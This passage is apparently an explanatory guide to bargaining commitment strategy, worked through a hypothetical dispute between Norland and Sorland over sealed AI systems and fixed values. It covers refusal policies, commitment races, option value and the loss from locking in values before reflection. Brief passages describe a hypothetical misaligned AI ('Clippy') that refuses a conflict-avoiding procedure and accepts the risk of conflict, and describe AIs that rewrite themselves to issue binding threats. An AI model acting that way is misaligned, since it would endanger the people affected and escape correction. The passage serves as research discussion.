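With b at 10 and a demand of 70, the limit falls from 71 per cent to 67. If Norland would lose the equivalent of 50 points in a breakdown (b = −50), the limit rises to 83 per cent. Even a small risk of breakdown can deter a rival that would lose a lot from one.

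The table shows the policy at work when a breakdown leaves each country with 10.

| Norland demands | Sorland accepts with a probability just under | Sorland expects under the policy | Sorland gets by conceding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 89% | 41 | 45 |
| 60 | 80% | 34 | 40 |
| 70 | 67% | 23 | 30 |
| 90 | 50% | 10 | 10 |

The limits for 60 and 70 are the same as the thresholds at the start of this section. Sorland chooses its chance of giving way so that Norland falls just short of breaking even.

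A government would find this policy hard to follow. Sorland's cabinet might agree to accept with 79 per cent probability, draw a number that means it must refuse, and then look for an excuse to draw again. If Norland expects that, the policy won't deter it. An AI system that applied the rule automatically would be more believable, but Sorland would then have as much trouble proving what its system does as Norland has with its own.

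### When the rival is already committed

The policy deters Norland only if Norland considers how Sorland would respond before deciding what to demand. If Norland sealed its system without considering Sorland at all, every refusal is a pure loss.

Soto argues that this trade-off is unavoidable. If an agent lets its actions depend on what its rival has done, it can choose the best response, but the rival can exploit that. If it doesn't, it is harder to exploit but will sometimes get into a fight it could have avoided. In his view, no rule can settle which is better without relying on what the agent believed about its likely rivals before it met this one.

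An example shows how much depends on those beliefs. Suppose some possible Norlands have sealed a demand for 60 per cent and would have done so whatever Sorland did. The rest are responsive, meaning they demand 60 only if they expect to gain from it and otherwise settle for 50. A breakdown again leaves Sorland with 10. The last two columns give Sorland's average share.

| Sorland's policy | Share from a responsive Norland | Share from a sealed Norland | Average if a quarter are sealed | Average if three-quarters are sealed |
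|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always concede | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Always refuse | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Accept just under 80% of the time | 50 | 34 | 46 | 38 |

Flat refusal beats conceding only if fewer than a quarter of possible Norlands are sealed. Yudkowsky's policy beats conceding as long as fewer than five-eighths are. This is a strong point in its favour, since Sorland can be quite wrong about its rival and still do better than if it had conceded. But if Sorland believed that more than five-eighths were already sealed, it would be right to concede, and updateless reasoning would lead it to do so.

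DiGiovanni makes a related criticism in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). He considers the common proposal that an agent should commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. He argues that this solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt the same policy or the rival chooses its own policy as a best response to it. He doubts that either condition holds. The agent following the fair policy has refused to adapt to its rival for fear of exploitation, so it can't be confident that the rival will adapt, since the rival may have the same fear.

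Two updateless agents could therefore end up in the same standoff as the drivers in Chicken. Each ignores the other's demand to keep its leverage, and the more it expects the other to back down, the more it demands. This can happen even if neither has overlooked anything obvious. DiGiovanni accepts that open-minded updatelessness, a version that lets an agent take account of ideas it hadn't thought of at first, could prevent commitments made out of simple ignorance, but he doesn't think it removes the incentive to ignore a rival's demand.

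### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

Fifty per cent is an obvious fair share for two identical countries. But if Norland has three people for every two in Sorland, many Norlanders will consider 60 per cent fair, while Sorland still expects an even split. Suppose both sincerely follow Yudkowsky's policy. If Norland makes the offer and asks for 60 per cent, Sorland refuses slightly more than 20 per cent of the time. If Sorland makes the offer and asks for 50 per cent, Norland refuses slightly more than 25 per cent of the time, because it thinks Sorland deserves only 40. The chance of a breakdown is therefore at least one in five, even though neither country is trying to exploit the other.

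In another proposal by Yudkowsky, which DiGiovanni discusses, each side starts from the outcome it considers fair, for example one worth 100 to each. If the other side won't agree, the first falls back to an outcome worth 98 to itself and 99 to the other, then to one worth 96 and 98, and so on until they reach an outcome both accept. Each step leaves the other side worse off than the deal the first side considers fair, so neither gains by pretending to have a more demanding idea of fairness. Both lose a little value but avoid a fight.

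DiGiovanni agrees that this works if both sides join the procedure, but he thinks one of them might refuse. He imagines a misaligned AI called Clippy bargaining with an aligned one called Friendly. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down, and doesn't much mind conflict. It refuses to join because it expects that Friendly would then know the worst outcome was ruled out and would ask for more. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand if Clippy joins, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded had Clippy not joined, which may be harder than verifying an ordinary commitment.

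Norland and Sorland would have an easier time than Clippy and Friendly, since they know each other and could argue about population figures in advance. Finding out what share Sorland considers fair would help an adviser more than knowing which decision theory its officials prefer, because a demand that Sorland considers fair doesn't trigger the policy.

### Would more capable agents solve the problem?

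Perhaps these difficulties only affect agents of roughly human ability. The online post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, is under no real pressure to commit quickly. An agent has to make its commitment before it reads its rival's, but it can think for as long as it likes before reading. Since every intelligent agent knows that its rivals may do the same, each will choose a demand likely to be compatible with theirs, which for two equals means about half.

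The post also proposes a way to limit the damage from small mistakes. Suppose both sides demand 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 per cent, and then a further half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each side's losses lead it to destroy more of the other's share, but this soon settles with both at 47 per cent. Without the further penalty, a side would risk nothing by demanding 70 per cent. It would get 70 if the other happened to ask for only 30, and otherwise would still get the 49 that a modest demand would have brought.

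This works well only when the two demands add up to slightly more than the total. If both sides demand d per cent and follow the same rule, each ends up with 200 − 3d per cent. Each side gets 47 per cent if both demand 51, 20 per cent if both demand 60, and nothing if both demand two-thirds. The author expects superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands accurately enough to stay near the middle, but this assumes much of what the post was meant to prove.

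The author soon had doubts too, and in a note added on 13 April 2025 put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent, because agents might accidentally imagine each other accurately before committing. Three days later, the author added another note reporting a "potentially fatal flaw".

The flaw concerns rivals that have made themselves completely unresponsive. Suppose Sorland generally refuses unfair demands but makes an exception for any rival that bound itself without knowing about the exception. The exception seems harmless, because a rival that didn't know about it couldn't have been encouraged by it to commit. In the example above, Sorland would get 40 per cent from a sealed Norland instead of 34. But if many countries reason this way, a country that binds itself blindly will do very well, and the race to commit starts again. The author now claims only that the scheme may keep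 a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

One reply to the post suggests a solution, which is to see Sorland's refusal of a rock's demand as punishment for the earlier decision to become a rock. Whoever made that decision could have foreseen the punishment. If exploiters start hiding where their rocks came from, other agents will learn to suspect all rocks. The post's author thinks this may be a better account than the original, but is less sure that it leads to fair outcomes. This account also assumes that whoever decided to become a rock had some idea of how others would respond, and a country that seals its system in a panic may not.

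Soto gives a more general reason to doubt that intelligence will solve the problem. As a machine gets better at Go, it beats humans more easily, but not copies of itself, because they improve too. He thinks bargaining is more like playing a copy, since smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to get a slightly larger share. He accepts that practical fixes suited to the rivals agents actually meet might nearly eliminate the problem, though he isn't sure he is that optimistic.

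DiGiovanni questions whether AI systems would converge. Two systems could accept the same decision theory as an ideal and still model a negotiation differently or give weight to different evidence. They might also have to bargain before they were very capable. He still thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, partly because a wider range of rivals will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one, but he objects to treating that outcome as guaranteed.

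Early commitment looks attractive only against a rival that Norland has particular reason to think will concede. If the optimists in this debate are right, capable rivals won't reward exploitative commitments, so Norland would gain nothing by making one. Even if the pessimists are right and some rivals will yield, others will be as stubborn as Norland.

### What to look for in a rival

The first evidence to consider is Sorland's record, especially cases in which it faced a demand it believed was binding and had something substantial to lose by refusing. A refusal when Sorland had nothing to lose is weak evidence of what it would do with 30 per cent of the solar system's resources at stake, and so is a concession to a demand it considered fair anyway.

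Even a good record is limited evidence. DiGiovanni points out in *Taboo "equilibrium"* that an agent's past decisions reflected its beliefs about others at the time, which it has probably revised since. The earlier cases may also have involved lower stakes, or laws and institutions that won't apply this time. If Sorland gave way in two fishing disputes, Norland should be somewhat more confident that it will give way again, but not close to certain.

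A published policy is worth more if it appeared before Norland began to consider committing, since it is meant to influence that decision. Norland's adviser should check whether the policy names a share that Sorland considers fair, how it treats demands above that share, and who can waive it. A rule that runs automatically deserves more weight than a minister's speech, because Sorland has an incentive to sound tougher than it is. DiGiovanni explains that if one agent can tell that another will adapt to its demand after seeing it, the first has a reason to demand more, so an agent that plans to adapt does better to hide that plan.

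The adviser should also ask how much Sorland can verify about Norland's motives as well as its system. If Sorland can inspect the system but can't discover why Norland built it, Sorland will have to guess whether refusal could have deterred Norland. With good access to Norland's records, Sorland could find out.

This last point matters more for fixed values than for a bare demand. A country may fix its values out of conviction, without thinking about its rivals, and Sorland might decide that punishing such a country would achieve nothing. So if Norland wants only leverage, it has a reason to claim conviction. But Sorland would look at the timing and at who had argued for the system, and a memo recommending fixed values as a way to win concessions would be strong evidence against the claim.

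The adviser can then turn these judgements into a probability. Suppose the adviser estimates a 50 per cent chance that Sorland always concedes, a 30 per cent chance that it follows Yudkowsky's policy and a 20 per cent chance that it flatly refuses. Against a demand for 60, Sorland gives way with a probability of about 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 74 per cent. Although Sorland will probably give way, Norland expects 47 per cent of the resources, three percentage points less than it would get by negotiating without a commitment.

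## Estimate what is lost by fixing values before reflection

Even if Sorland gives way, Norland's AI system will spend the country's share according to values that Norland never finished examining. Retained value (q) is the fraction of the share's worth that remains when it is spent this way. If q is 0.7, a Norland that had finished examining its values would consider 60 per cent of the solar system's resources, controlled by the sealed system, worth only as much as 42 per cent used well. That is less than the 50 per cent it expected from ordinary talks. At a 60 per cent share, each change of 0.1 in q changes this value by six percentage points, more than half of the ten points gained by the commitment.

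### What an irreversible choice gives up

The standard way to estimate such a loss comes from the economics of wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied whether to develop land that nobody could later restore. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) recount in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher found an extra benefit in leaving the land alone when its owner will learn more about the consequences of development over time. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value, or just option value. The OECD treats it as the value of the information that arrives during a delay.

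Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, later set out the reasoning in two periods. In the first, the owner develops either the whole tract or none of it. If she has kept the land, she chooses again in the second. If she has learned nothing in between, she picks the use that looks better on average. If she has learned what each use is really worth, she picks the better one. The option value is the difference:

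E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]).

Here P and D are the later benefits of preserving and developing the land, and E is the average over everything the owner might learn. The difference can't be negative, because choosing after seeing the answer is at least as good as choosing before.

Norland's choice has the same form. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that reflection would confirm its plan for human settlements, and a 40 per cent chance that reflection would lead it to prefer using the resources for digital minds. The use Norland would prefer after reflection is worth 1 per unit of resources, and the other is worth 0.25.

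| What Norland does | Worth if reflection favours settlements (60%) | Worth if it favours digital minds (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes settlements now | 1 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Fixes digital minds now | 0.25 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Fixes a compromise now | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reflects, then chooses | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If Norland fixes settlements, q is 0.7 and the option value is 0.3 per unit. The compromise raises q to 0.8. Dividing the resources equally between the two uses would give a q of only 0.625, so to reach 0.8 the compromise must include projects that serve both ends. Such projects may not exist, but a party that has to commit early should at least look for them before committing to its favourite plan.

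In *Decision Flexibility*, Chávez and Shachter (1995) define an action's brittleness as how far it falls short, on average, of the best action for each possible outcome. In the table, fixing settlements has a brittleness of 0.3 and the compromise has a brittleness of 0.2. Chávez and Shachter prove that the least brittle action always has the highest expected value, so Norland needs no separate rule for staying flexible about the possibilities it has listed.

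Chávez and Shachter's result doesn't help with possibilities missing from the list. They imagine someone ferrying missionaries across a river who prepares for a snapped oar and a thunderstorm, and then the boat springs a leak. A government in 1750 that listed its moral doubts would probably have left out factory farming, and it could not have listed digital minds. An estimate of q that covers only the known questions is therefore probably too high.

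An option can also be valuable even if its holder will probably never use it. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann consider a partly hypothetical case in which breeders might turn a wild relative of corn from a remote part of Mexico into a crop that grows back every year. They assume only a 25 per cent chance that preserving the plant's habitat will bring any benefit. The expected later benefits are $0.76 billion from preservation and $3.11 billion from development, yet the option value is still $0.33 billion. The owner should develop only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.33 billion. Norland's leaders could likewise be fairly sure of their values and still have something substantial to lose by fixing them.

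Officials who have decided to commit may report that more moral inquiry would be useless. Given their decision, they are right, because the answers could no longer change anything. Similarly, information has no value to an owner who will develop the land regardless. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish this value of information from option value, which is positive even for that owner. The officials' report is therefore no evidence that q is high.

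Option value also depends on learning something during the delay. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive whatever the owner did, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call independent learning. Moral insight doesn't arrive so reliably. If Norland waits ten years without funding research or holding a public debate, it runs all the risks of waiting and learns little. It might also learn some things only by acting, such as what life in a settlement is like. Norland could find this out without fixing anything by starting a small settlement that it could later abandon.

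Option value originally concerned uncertainty about facts. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) extends it to uncertainty about future preferences, and finds that under certain conditions it has the same effect as a lower discount rate on future benefits. Norland's case goes further, because Norland wants to know which preferences it would have good reason to hold.

### How reflection improves a choice

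In 1967, I. J. Good published a theorem that, under broad conditions, free evidence about the world can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, the philosophers London and Mohseni (2025) model inquiry into one's own values and prove a similar theorem about it.

Their agent starts with a coarse description of an action, such as "build settlements". To refine it, she divides it into more specific versions, such as settlements with wild animals and settlements without. She doesn't yet know how she will value each version once she has thought about it, but she has beliefs about how that might turn out. Call the two values u₁ and u₂, and let p be the probability that the coarse action would have turned out to be the first version. The main assumption, which the paper calls the refinement reflection principle, is

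present value of the action = E[p·u₁ + (1 − p)·u₂].

This means the agent can't expect reflection to make the action look better or worse overall. If Norland expects to think less of settlements after ten years of debate, it should think less of them already. The other assumption is that u₁ and u₂ have some chance of differing.

Suppose Norland believes that one version of its settlement plan is worth 70 and the other 30, but doesn't know which is which. If it builds without reflecting, it is equally likely to end up with either, so it values the plan at 50. Reflection would let it choose the version worth 70, a gain of 20. Norland's opinion of settlements in general doesn't have to improve for this to happen, since the two versions still average 50. The proof uses the fact that the larger of two different numbers exceeds any weighted average that gives some weight to each. Free reflection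 therefore has positive expected value, and each further refinement adds more as long as the agent thinks it might find a difference that matters.

Refinement can also settle a conflict between values. Half of Norland's cabinet might care most about room for people and the other half about sparing animals. Building settlements scores 8 for people and 3 for animals, while leaving the territory empty scores 2 and 6. To choose between them, the cabinet needs an exchange rate between people and animals, and it can't agree on one. If somebody thinks of a kind of settlement that scores 9 and 7, the cabinet can choose it without an exchange rate. London and Mohseni show that refinement has some chance of finding such an option, provided the agent's uncertainty allows for one. Refinement may also leave the conflict unresolved.

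These results support only part of the case for waiting. London and Mohseni say they are modelling a more precise specification of commitments the agent already endorses, and they set aside changes that transform its preferences. Aristotle would have needed to abandon his view of slavery rather than make it more precise. A capable AI system with fixed values might also be able to refine its options itself. If Norland's system understood why people want settlements, it could work out which kind serves them best. It could not do this if Norland had sealed a crude target, such as the number of buildings.

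### How long to keep reflecting

Reflection usually takes time and effort, so London and Mohseni add a fixed penalty for each round of refinement. They assume that the expected gains fall with each round and approach zero. The best policy is then to continue while the expected gain from the next round is at least as large as the penalty.

The main risk for Norland in taking time to reflect is that Sorland will bind itself first. If there is a 20 per cent chance of this each year, and it would reduce Norland's share from 50 to 40 per cent, each year of reflection reduces Norland's expected share by about two percentage points. If four successive years of reflection would improve Norland's use of its share by the equivalent of 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points, Norland should reflect for three years, gaining 17.5 points and losing about six. If the yearly risk were 60 per cent, the expected loss would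 be six points a year, and Norland should stop after one year.

Moral progress may not slow down every year. If the first two years of reflection would each yield one point and the third would yield ten, a country that looked only one year ahead would compare a gain of one point with a loss of two and never start. It would miss a three-year gain of 12 points for a loss of six. The assumption of falling returns excludes this case, but people may need a long time to notice a serious error, especially one that benefits them. An adviser should therefore estimate what several years of reflection could achieve together, and a disappointing first year isn't a good enough reason to stop.

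### The orange that two people want

Learning more can hurt a party that faces a rival, because the rival may respond to what the party has learned. London and Mohseni argue that a party still gains from refining its values in two such settings.

London and Mohseni first consider a zero-sum game, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. One player splits one of her moves into two versions. This changes both players' payoffs by amounts that average zero, but the changes don't have to be opposites. Sometimes both players prefer the same version, and the worse one drops out. London and Mohseni conclude that the expected total of the two payoffs rises above zero, as long as the players settle on whichever stable outcome has the highest total. The theorem doesn't show that each player gains. Norland could lose two points while Sorland gained five, and the total would still have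 risen. The theorem also doesn't apply to games like chess or poker, where the rules make one side's gain the other's loss.

The second setting is bargaining, which they introduce with a story about an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange. At first each sees only a fruit to divide or fight over. After thinking or talking, they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker mainly wants the rind, to flavour pastries.

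Suppose the arborist gives the seeds a weight of 0.8 and the rind 0.2, while the baker gives the seeds 0.2 and the rind 0.8. Each values any part of the seeds or rind in proportion to its size.

| Deal | Worth to the arborist | Worth to the baker |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes half the seeds and half the rind | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The arborist commits to 70% of both and the baker gives way | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The arborist takes the seeds and the baker takes the rind | 0.8 | 0.8 |

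The arborist's commitment succeeds completely, and she still does worse than if she had found out what she wanted. The even split was only the best deal she could see before reflecting, so comparing her 0.7 with the 0.5 from that split will mislead her into thinking that committing paid off.

The theorem behind the story uses the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. London and Mohseni assume that two similar parties start with a single resource, then discover that it has two components they can divide separately. If the parties might weight the components differently, both expect to gain, and the gains are largest when their weights are exactly opposed.

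If the arborist and the baker both turned out to want mainly seeds, with the same weights, dividing the orange by component would not help them both. They would be back to 0.5 each, which is less than a successful commitment would be worth. Suppose their weights are opposed, as in the table, with probability x, and identical otherwise. Reflection then yields an average of 0.8x + 0.5(1 − x), which exceeds 0.7 only if x is above two-thirds. Norland should therefore ask whether it and Sorland are likely to want different things. The case for reflection is stronger if one might come to care mainly about metals and the other about living space than if both will want as much energy as they can get.

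The proof of the bargaining theorem also relies on the claim that Nash's solution never makes either side worse off when more deals become possible, which isn't true in general. Suppose each side gets 0 without an agreement and 75 from the best known deal. Reflection then reveals a deal that gives Norland 100 and Sorland 70. The product of their gains rises from 5,625 to 7,000, so the solution moves to the new deal and Sorland loses 5. Both sides gain in the orange example, but Norland can't assume that every discovery will be good for both countries.

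The arborist's loss also depends on what she committed to. If she had secured 70 per cent of both components and then reflected, she could have traded most of her rind for the baker's seeds. Under Nash's solution, that trade gives her about 0.81 and the baker 0.75. If she had committed to the view that every part of an orange is equally good, she would have had no reason to look for this trade and would have given up seeds as readily as rind.

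### When the rival does not wait

In London and Mohseni's model, no party commits while another is still reflecting on its values. The parties refine their values while the outcome of failing to agree stays the same, and then they bargain. This is the paper's most important limitation for Norland, because the whole case for committing early is that Sorland might commit first.

In the orange example, the arborist would end up with 0.3 if the baker bound himself to 70 per cent of both components while she was still thinking. If the probability of this is h, reflection is worth 0.8 − 0.5h to her. That beats the 0.7 she would get from a commitment sure to succeed only if h is below 20 per cent. If her commitment instead had an 80 per cent chance of success and left her with nothing otherwise, it would be worth 0.56, and reflection would be better as long as h was below 48 per cent.

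The model also assumes common knowledge, meaning that both sides share the same beliefs about the game and each knows that the other does. A real baker might guess that the arborist wants the seeds and pretend to want them himself, so he could charge her for giving them up. London and Mohseni acknowledge that the gains may shrink without common knowledge, and leave open what happens when parties signal that they intend to reflect.

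The danger of waiting should not affect an adviser's estimate of q. A high chance that Sorland will move first may justify an early commitment, but it doesn't make Norland's unexamined values any better. If the adviser raises q because time is short, the same danger will count twice in favour of committing.

### Reasons to expect a large loss

The philosopher Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that present societies are probably committing some serious, large-scale wrong without knowing it. His first argument, like MacAskill's, is historical: past societies committed such wrongs, and it would be surprising if the present were the first exception. His second is that to avoid catastrophe, a society has to be right about many different questions, including who matters, what is good for them, and what it owes to future people.

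A rough calculation illustrates the second argument. If Norland faced ten independent moral questions and had a 90 per cent chance of being right on each, its chance of being right on all ten would be only 35 per cent. The questions are unlikely to be fully independent, since a country that reasons well about one will probably reason well about others. A high chance of some error also doesn't by itself imply a low q. If Norland is almost certainly wrong about something that affects only 2 per cent of its resources, q is still about 0.98.

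*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for Forethought, argues that even a future most people today would consider wonderful could fall far short of the best one possible, because a single moral flaw might be enough to lose most of the value. This could happen, for example, if the value of a future depends on several factors multiplied together. If there are five factors, such as how many beings there are and how well their lives go, Norland might achieve 80 per cent of what is possible on each. Then q would be 0.8 if the factors were added with equal weight, but 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, if they were multiplied.

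So the estimate depends heavily on whether value multiplies in this way. Someone who thinks a future is good enough once everyone in it has a decent life will see little difference between Norland's plan and the best possible one, so on that view q could be 0.9 or more. Someone who thinks every unit of resources should produce as much good as possible will usually arrive at a much lower figure, because a merely pleasant use might be a small fraction as good as the ideal. Norland doesn't know which view it would hold after reflection, so its estimate has to give some weight to each.

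### Reasons to expect a smaller loss

Some apparent moral uncertainty is uncertainty about facts, and a system with fixed values can still learn facts. Suppose Norland seals the instruction to care about anything that can suffer. If the system later discovers that digital minds can suffer, it will care about them, and Norland will lose nothing on that question by having committed early. Norland would have lost a great deal by sealing a list of the beings that mattered instead. Broadly stated values therefore tend to have a higher q than specific ones, although Norland could still be wrong to make suffering the test.

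The definition of q also assumes that reflection would lead a person to a single set of values. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith questions whether it would, even under ideal conditions. One could idealise a person's thinking in many ways, such as by choosing different teachers or a different order of arguments. These might lead to different values, and it isn't clear what would make one set the right one.

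This could greatly reduce the loss. For example, Norland's reflection might lead to one of two endpoints, depending on which books its leaders read first. By the standards of each endpoint, its own values score 1, Norland's present values score 0.6, and the other endpoint's values score 0.2. If only the endpoint that Norland reaches counts, q is 0.6. But if both count equally, either endpoint's values score an average of (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, the same as Norland's present values. Reflection would then have gained Norland nothing, so q is effectively 1.

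This argument is weaker than it appears, because it depends on the endpoints being very different. Suppose they differed on art and music, but at either one Norland would condemn one of its current practices. Then locking in that practice would be a loss whichever endpoint Norland would have reached. Many past moral errors look like this. For example, people who now disagree about almost everything else in ethics agree that slavery was wrong.

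Reflection could also make good values worse. During ten years of debate, a faction might take over the schools, or a persuasive AI adviser might lead the cabinet step by step to a conclusion it should have rejected. The refinement reflection principle doesn't allow for this, because it requires the agent to treat how she expects to value an action later as a guide to what it is worth now. That is reasonable if she expects to think carefully, but someone who knows he will want to drive home after six beers has no reason to want that now.

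Only changes that Norland would endorse on examination belong in q, but a corrupted Norland would endorse its corruption. The adviser should therefore compare fixed values with the expected result of reflection, including the chance that it goes wrong. Suppose the values produced by sound reflection are worth 1, but there is a 20 per cent chance that reflection goes wrong and produces values worth 0.3. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.86. If Norland's present values are worth 0.7, the effective q is 0.7/0.86, or about 0.81, which is moderately higher than 0.7. The loss would disappear only if corruption were both likely and severe.

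### A party that is certain of its values

If Norland were completely sure of its present values, it would expect to lose nothing by committing to them early. In London and Mohseni's model, it would be certain that both versions of the settlement plan were worth 50, so choosing between them after reflection would also yield 50. Their theorem wouldn't apply, because it requires some chance that reflection will reveal a difference between the versions. From Norland's standpoint, q would be 1 and any increase in its share would be a net gain. A rival with the same certainty would also expect to lose nothing by committing.

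Certainty has this effect whether or not it is justified. A country may report a q of 1 because it has examined its values for two centuries and found no good objections left, or because it has never examined them and has heard no objections. An adviser can try to tell these cases apart by asking what objections the country has considered, whether dissenters were free to make them, and when it last changed its mind about anything important. If the answers are poor, the adviser should use a lower q than the country reports and explain why.

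It is odd to tell a party that it will lose by a standard it doesn't yet accept, but in practice most parties already accept the standard in general terms. Few governments would say they want to act on their current opinions even if those opinions rest on a mistake. If Norland did say this and meant it, the adviser could still object on behalf of its future citizens, or of the animals and digital minds its system might mistreat. But that would be a moral objection to Norland's plan, separate from Norland's own loss.

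Even from the standpoint of a reflective Norland, an adviser must decide how to average over the conclusions it might reach. The first table put every possible conclusion on the same scale, with the best use of resources worth 1 in each case. If digital minds matter, however, each unit of resources might do three times as much good, so the best use would be worth 3. Fixing settlements would then yield 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.9, while reflecting first would yield 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3, or 1.8. That lowers q from 0.7 to 0.9/1.8, or 0.5. The adjustment is legitimate, but anyone could use it to push q down by imagining larger stakes, so an adviser should report q with and without it.

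### A figure for Norland

To estimate the loss, the adviser can list the questions on which Norland might change its mind, remove those the sealed system could answer later, and judge the rest one at a time. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Open question | Could the sealed system answer it later? | Chance that reflection would change Norland's mind | Worth retained if it would | Average retained |
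|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can digital minds suffer? | Yes, if its values cover anything that suffers | Not needed | Not needed | 1 |
| Do animals matter nearly as much as people? | No | 30% | 0.6 | 0.88 |
| Would fewer people with better lives be preferable? | No | 25% | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Something nobody has thought of | No | 20% | 0.5 | 0.90 |

If the questions are independent and each error removes a fraction of the remaining value, the averages multiply to about 0.69. If we also allow a 10 per cent chance that reflection goes wrong, and again rate the result at 0.3, the figure rises to about 0.74.

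The last row is a guess, and the estimate is very sensitive to it. An even chance of an unknown error that left only a fifth of the value would lower the product to 0.46, before any allowance for bad reflection. But q could reach 0.9 if Norland came to believe that reflection has many endpoints with equal authority, or that a decent life for everyone is nearly as good as a future can be. A central figure of 0.7, with a range from 0.45 to 0.9, fairly summarizes Norland's position. The range is wide because nobody has found a way to measure q, and an adviser who offers a much narrower one should have to justify the extra confidence.

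Before deciding, Norland could narrow the range at little expense by giving separate groups of citizens a year to examine the same questions, with different advisers and reading lists, and comparing their conclusions. If most groups move away from the current values in the same direction, q is probably low. If they move in different directions, there may be no single endpoint, and the loss may be smaller than it looked. If they hardly move, Norland has some evidence that q is high, although a year is short and the groups would share many blind spots.

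## Estimate the chance that both sides commit to incompatible demands

The estimates so far have assumed that Sorland sees Norland's commitment before deciding what to do. But Sorland may have sealed a system of its own the same week. If both systems demand 60 per cent, neither country can lower its demand and each gets only the breakdown payoff (b). The collision chance (r) is the probability that this happens. With the demand (d) at 60 and b at 10, each ten-point increase in r lowers Norland's expected share by five percentage points.

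If Sorland announced years ago that it would reject any demand above half, that rule belongs in the estimate of whether Sorland will give way, while the same rule adopted in secret belongs in r. Counting it in both would make committing look worse than it is.

### Why agents race to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about consequences will tend to make commitments too early. Such agents don't care how a situation came about, even if someone created it to exploit them. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they expect to yield without retaliating, and they yield to credible threats unless that would invite too many more. Concern for reputation usually restrains this behavior. Even such an agent won't hand its lunch money to a school bully if it expects to lose it every day afterwards. But when a single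 encounter matters enough, reputation counts for less, and whoever commits first can largely dictate what the other does.

Which side counts as first depends on what each has learned about the other by the time it chooses, rather than on the calendar. Suppose Norland seals its system in March and Sorland seals one in June, but Sorland doesn't find out about Norland's until August. Sorland chose as if Norland had done nothing, so Norland's three-month lead won it no leverage, and the two countries end up committed to incompatible demands. If Sorland had instead worked out in January that Norland was certain to seal its system in March, it might have dropped its own plans before Norland did anything. A country that refuses to look at its rival's commitments can therefore go on acting as if it were first for as long as it likes.

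Kokotajlo argues that capable agents who see the danger have a reason to think longer and choose more sensible commitments, but also a reason to commit before they have finished thinking, because others may already be learning about them. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either letting a pot of money grow or ending the game by taking most of it. Both would gain by letting it grow, but each is tempted to take the money just before the other does.

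He also considers the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Unlike people, an AI could bind itself by altering its code, and it might find it easier to prove that it had done so. Some AIs may be harder to retaliate against, or may not expect to meet other powerful agents who would punish them for showing weakness. And people do get into ruinous fights, especially where no authority can stop them. Two states dividing the solar system would be in roughly that position.

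Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a big problem and doesn't claim that disaster is the default. His argument gives Norland a reason to expect commitments to come too early, but it doesn't provide a probability.

### Two reasonable standards that collide

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs that don't want to exploit anybody each think about game theory for a while and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, discover the difference, and can't avoid all-out war.

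The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained from any deal the other would accept. The Nash solution from the orange example instead maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The two solutions often lead to the same deal, but they differ when one side can use much less than the other.

Suppose Norland and Sorland have 100 units of metal to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. Norland can use every unit, but Sorland has a smaller industry, and any metal beyond 50 units is worthless to it.

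| Division (Norland–Sorland) | Product of gains | Norland's fraction of its maximum | Sorland's fraction of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 2,500 | 50% | 100% |
| 60–40 | 2,400 | 60% | 80% |
| 66.7–33.3 | 2,222 | 67% | 67% |

The Nash solution is the equal split, because giving Norland any more reduces the product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction f of its maximum. Since 100f + 50f must equal 100, f is two-thirds, and Norland gets 66.7 units.

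Each country can plausibly defend its preferred standard. Sorlanders can say that two equal parties should get equal amounts, and that nobody should lose out for having modest needs. Norlanders can say that an equal split gives Sorland everything it could use but Norland only half of what it could use. If each country seals a system that insists on its preferred standard, the demands add up to 116.7 units when only 100 are available.

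Under Yudkowsky's policy of refusing unfair offers only some of the time, this disagreement would cause a breakdown in slightly more than a quarter of cases if Norland made the offer. If each system always punished what it considered unfair, talks would break down every time.

Agreeing on the formula wouldn't be enough either. Suppose both countries adopt the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but Sorland expects its industry to grow and says it could use 80 units. Sorland then calculates that it deserves 44.4 units, while Norland still claims 66.7. Their demands overlap by 11 units because they disagree about how much Sorland's industry will grow.

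### Demands that cross before anyone can check them

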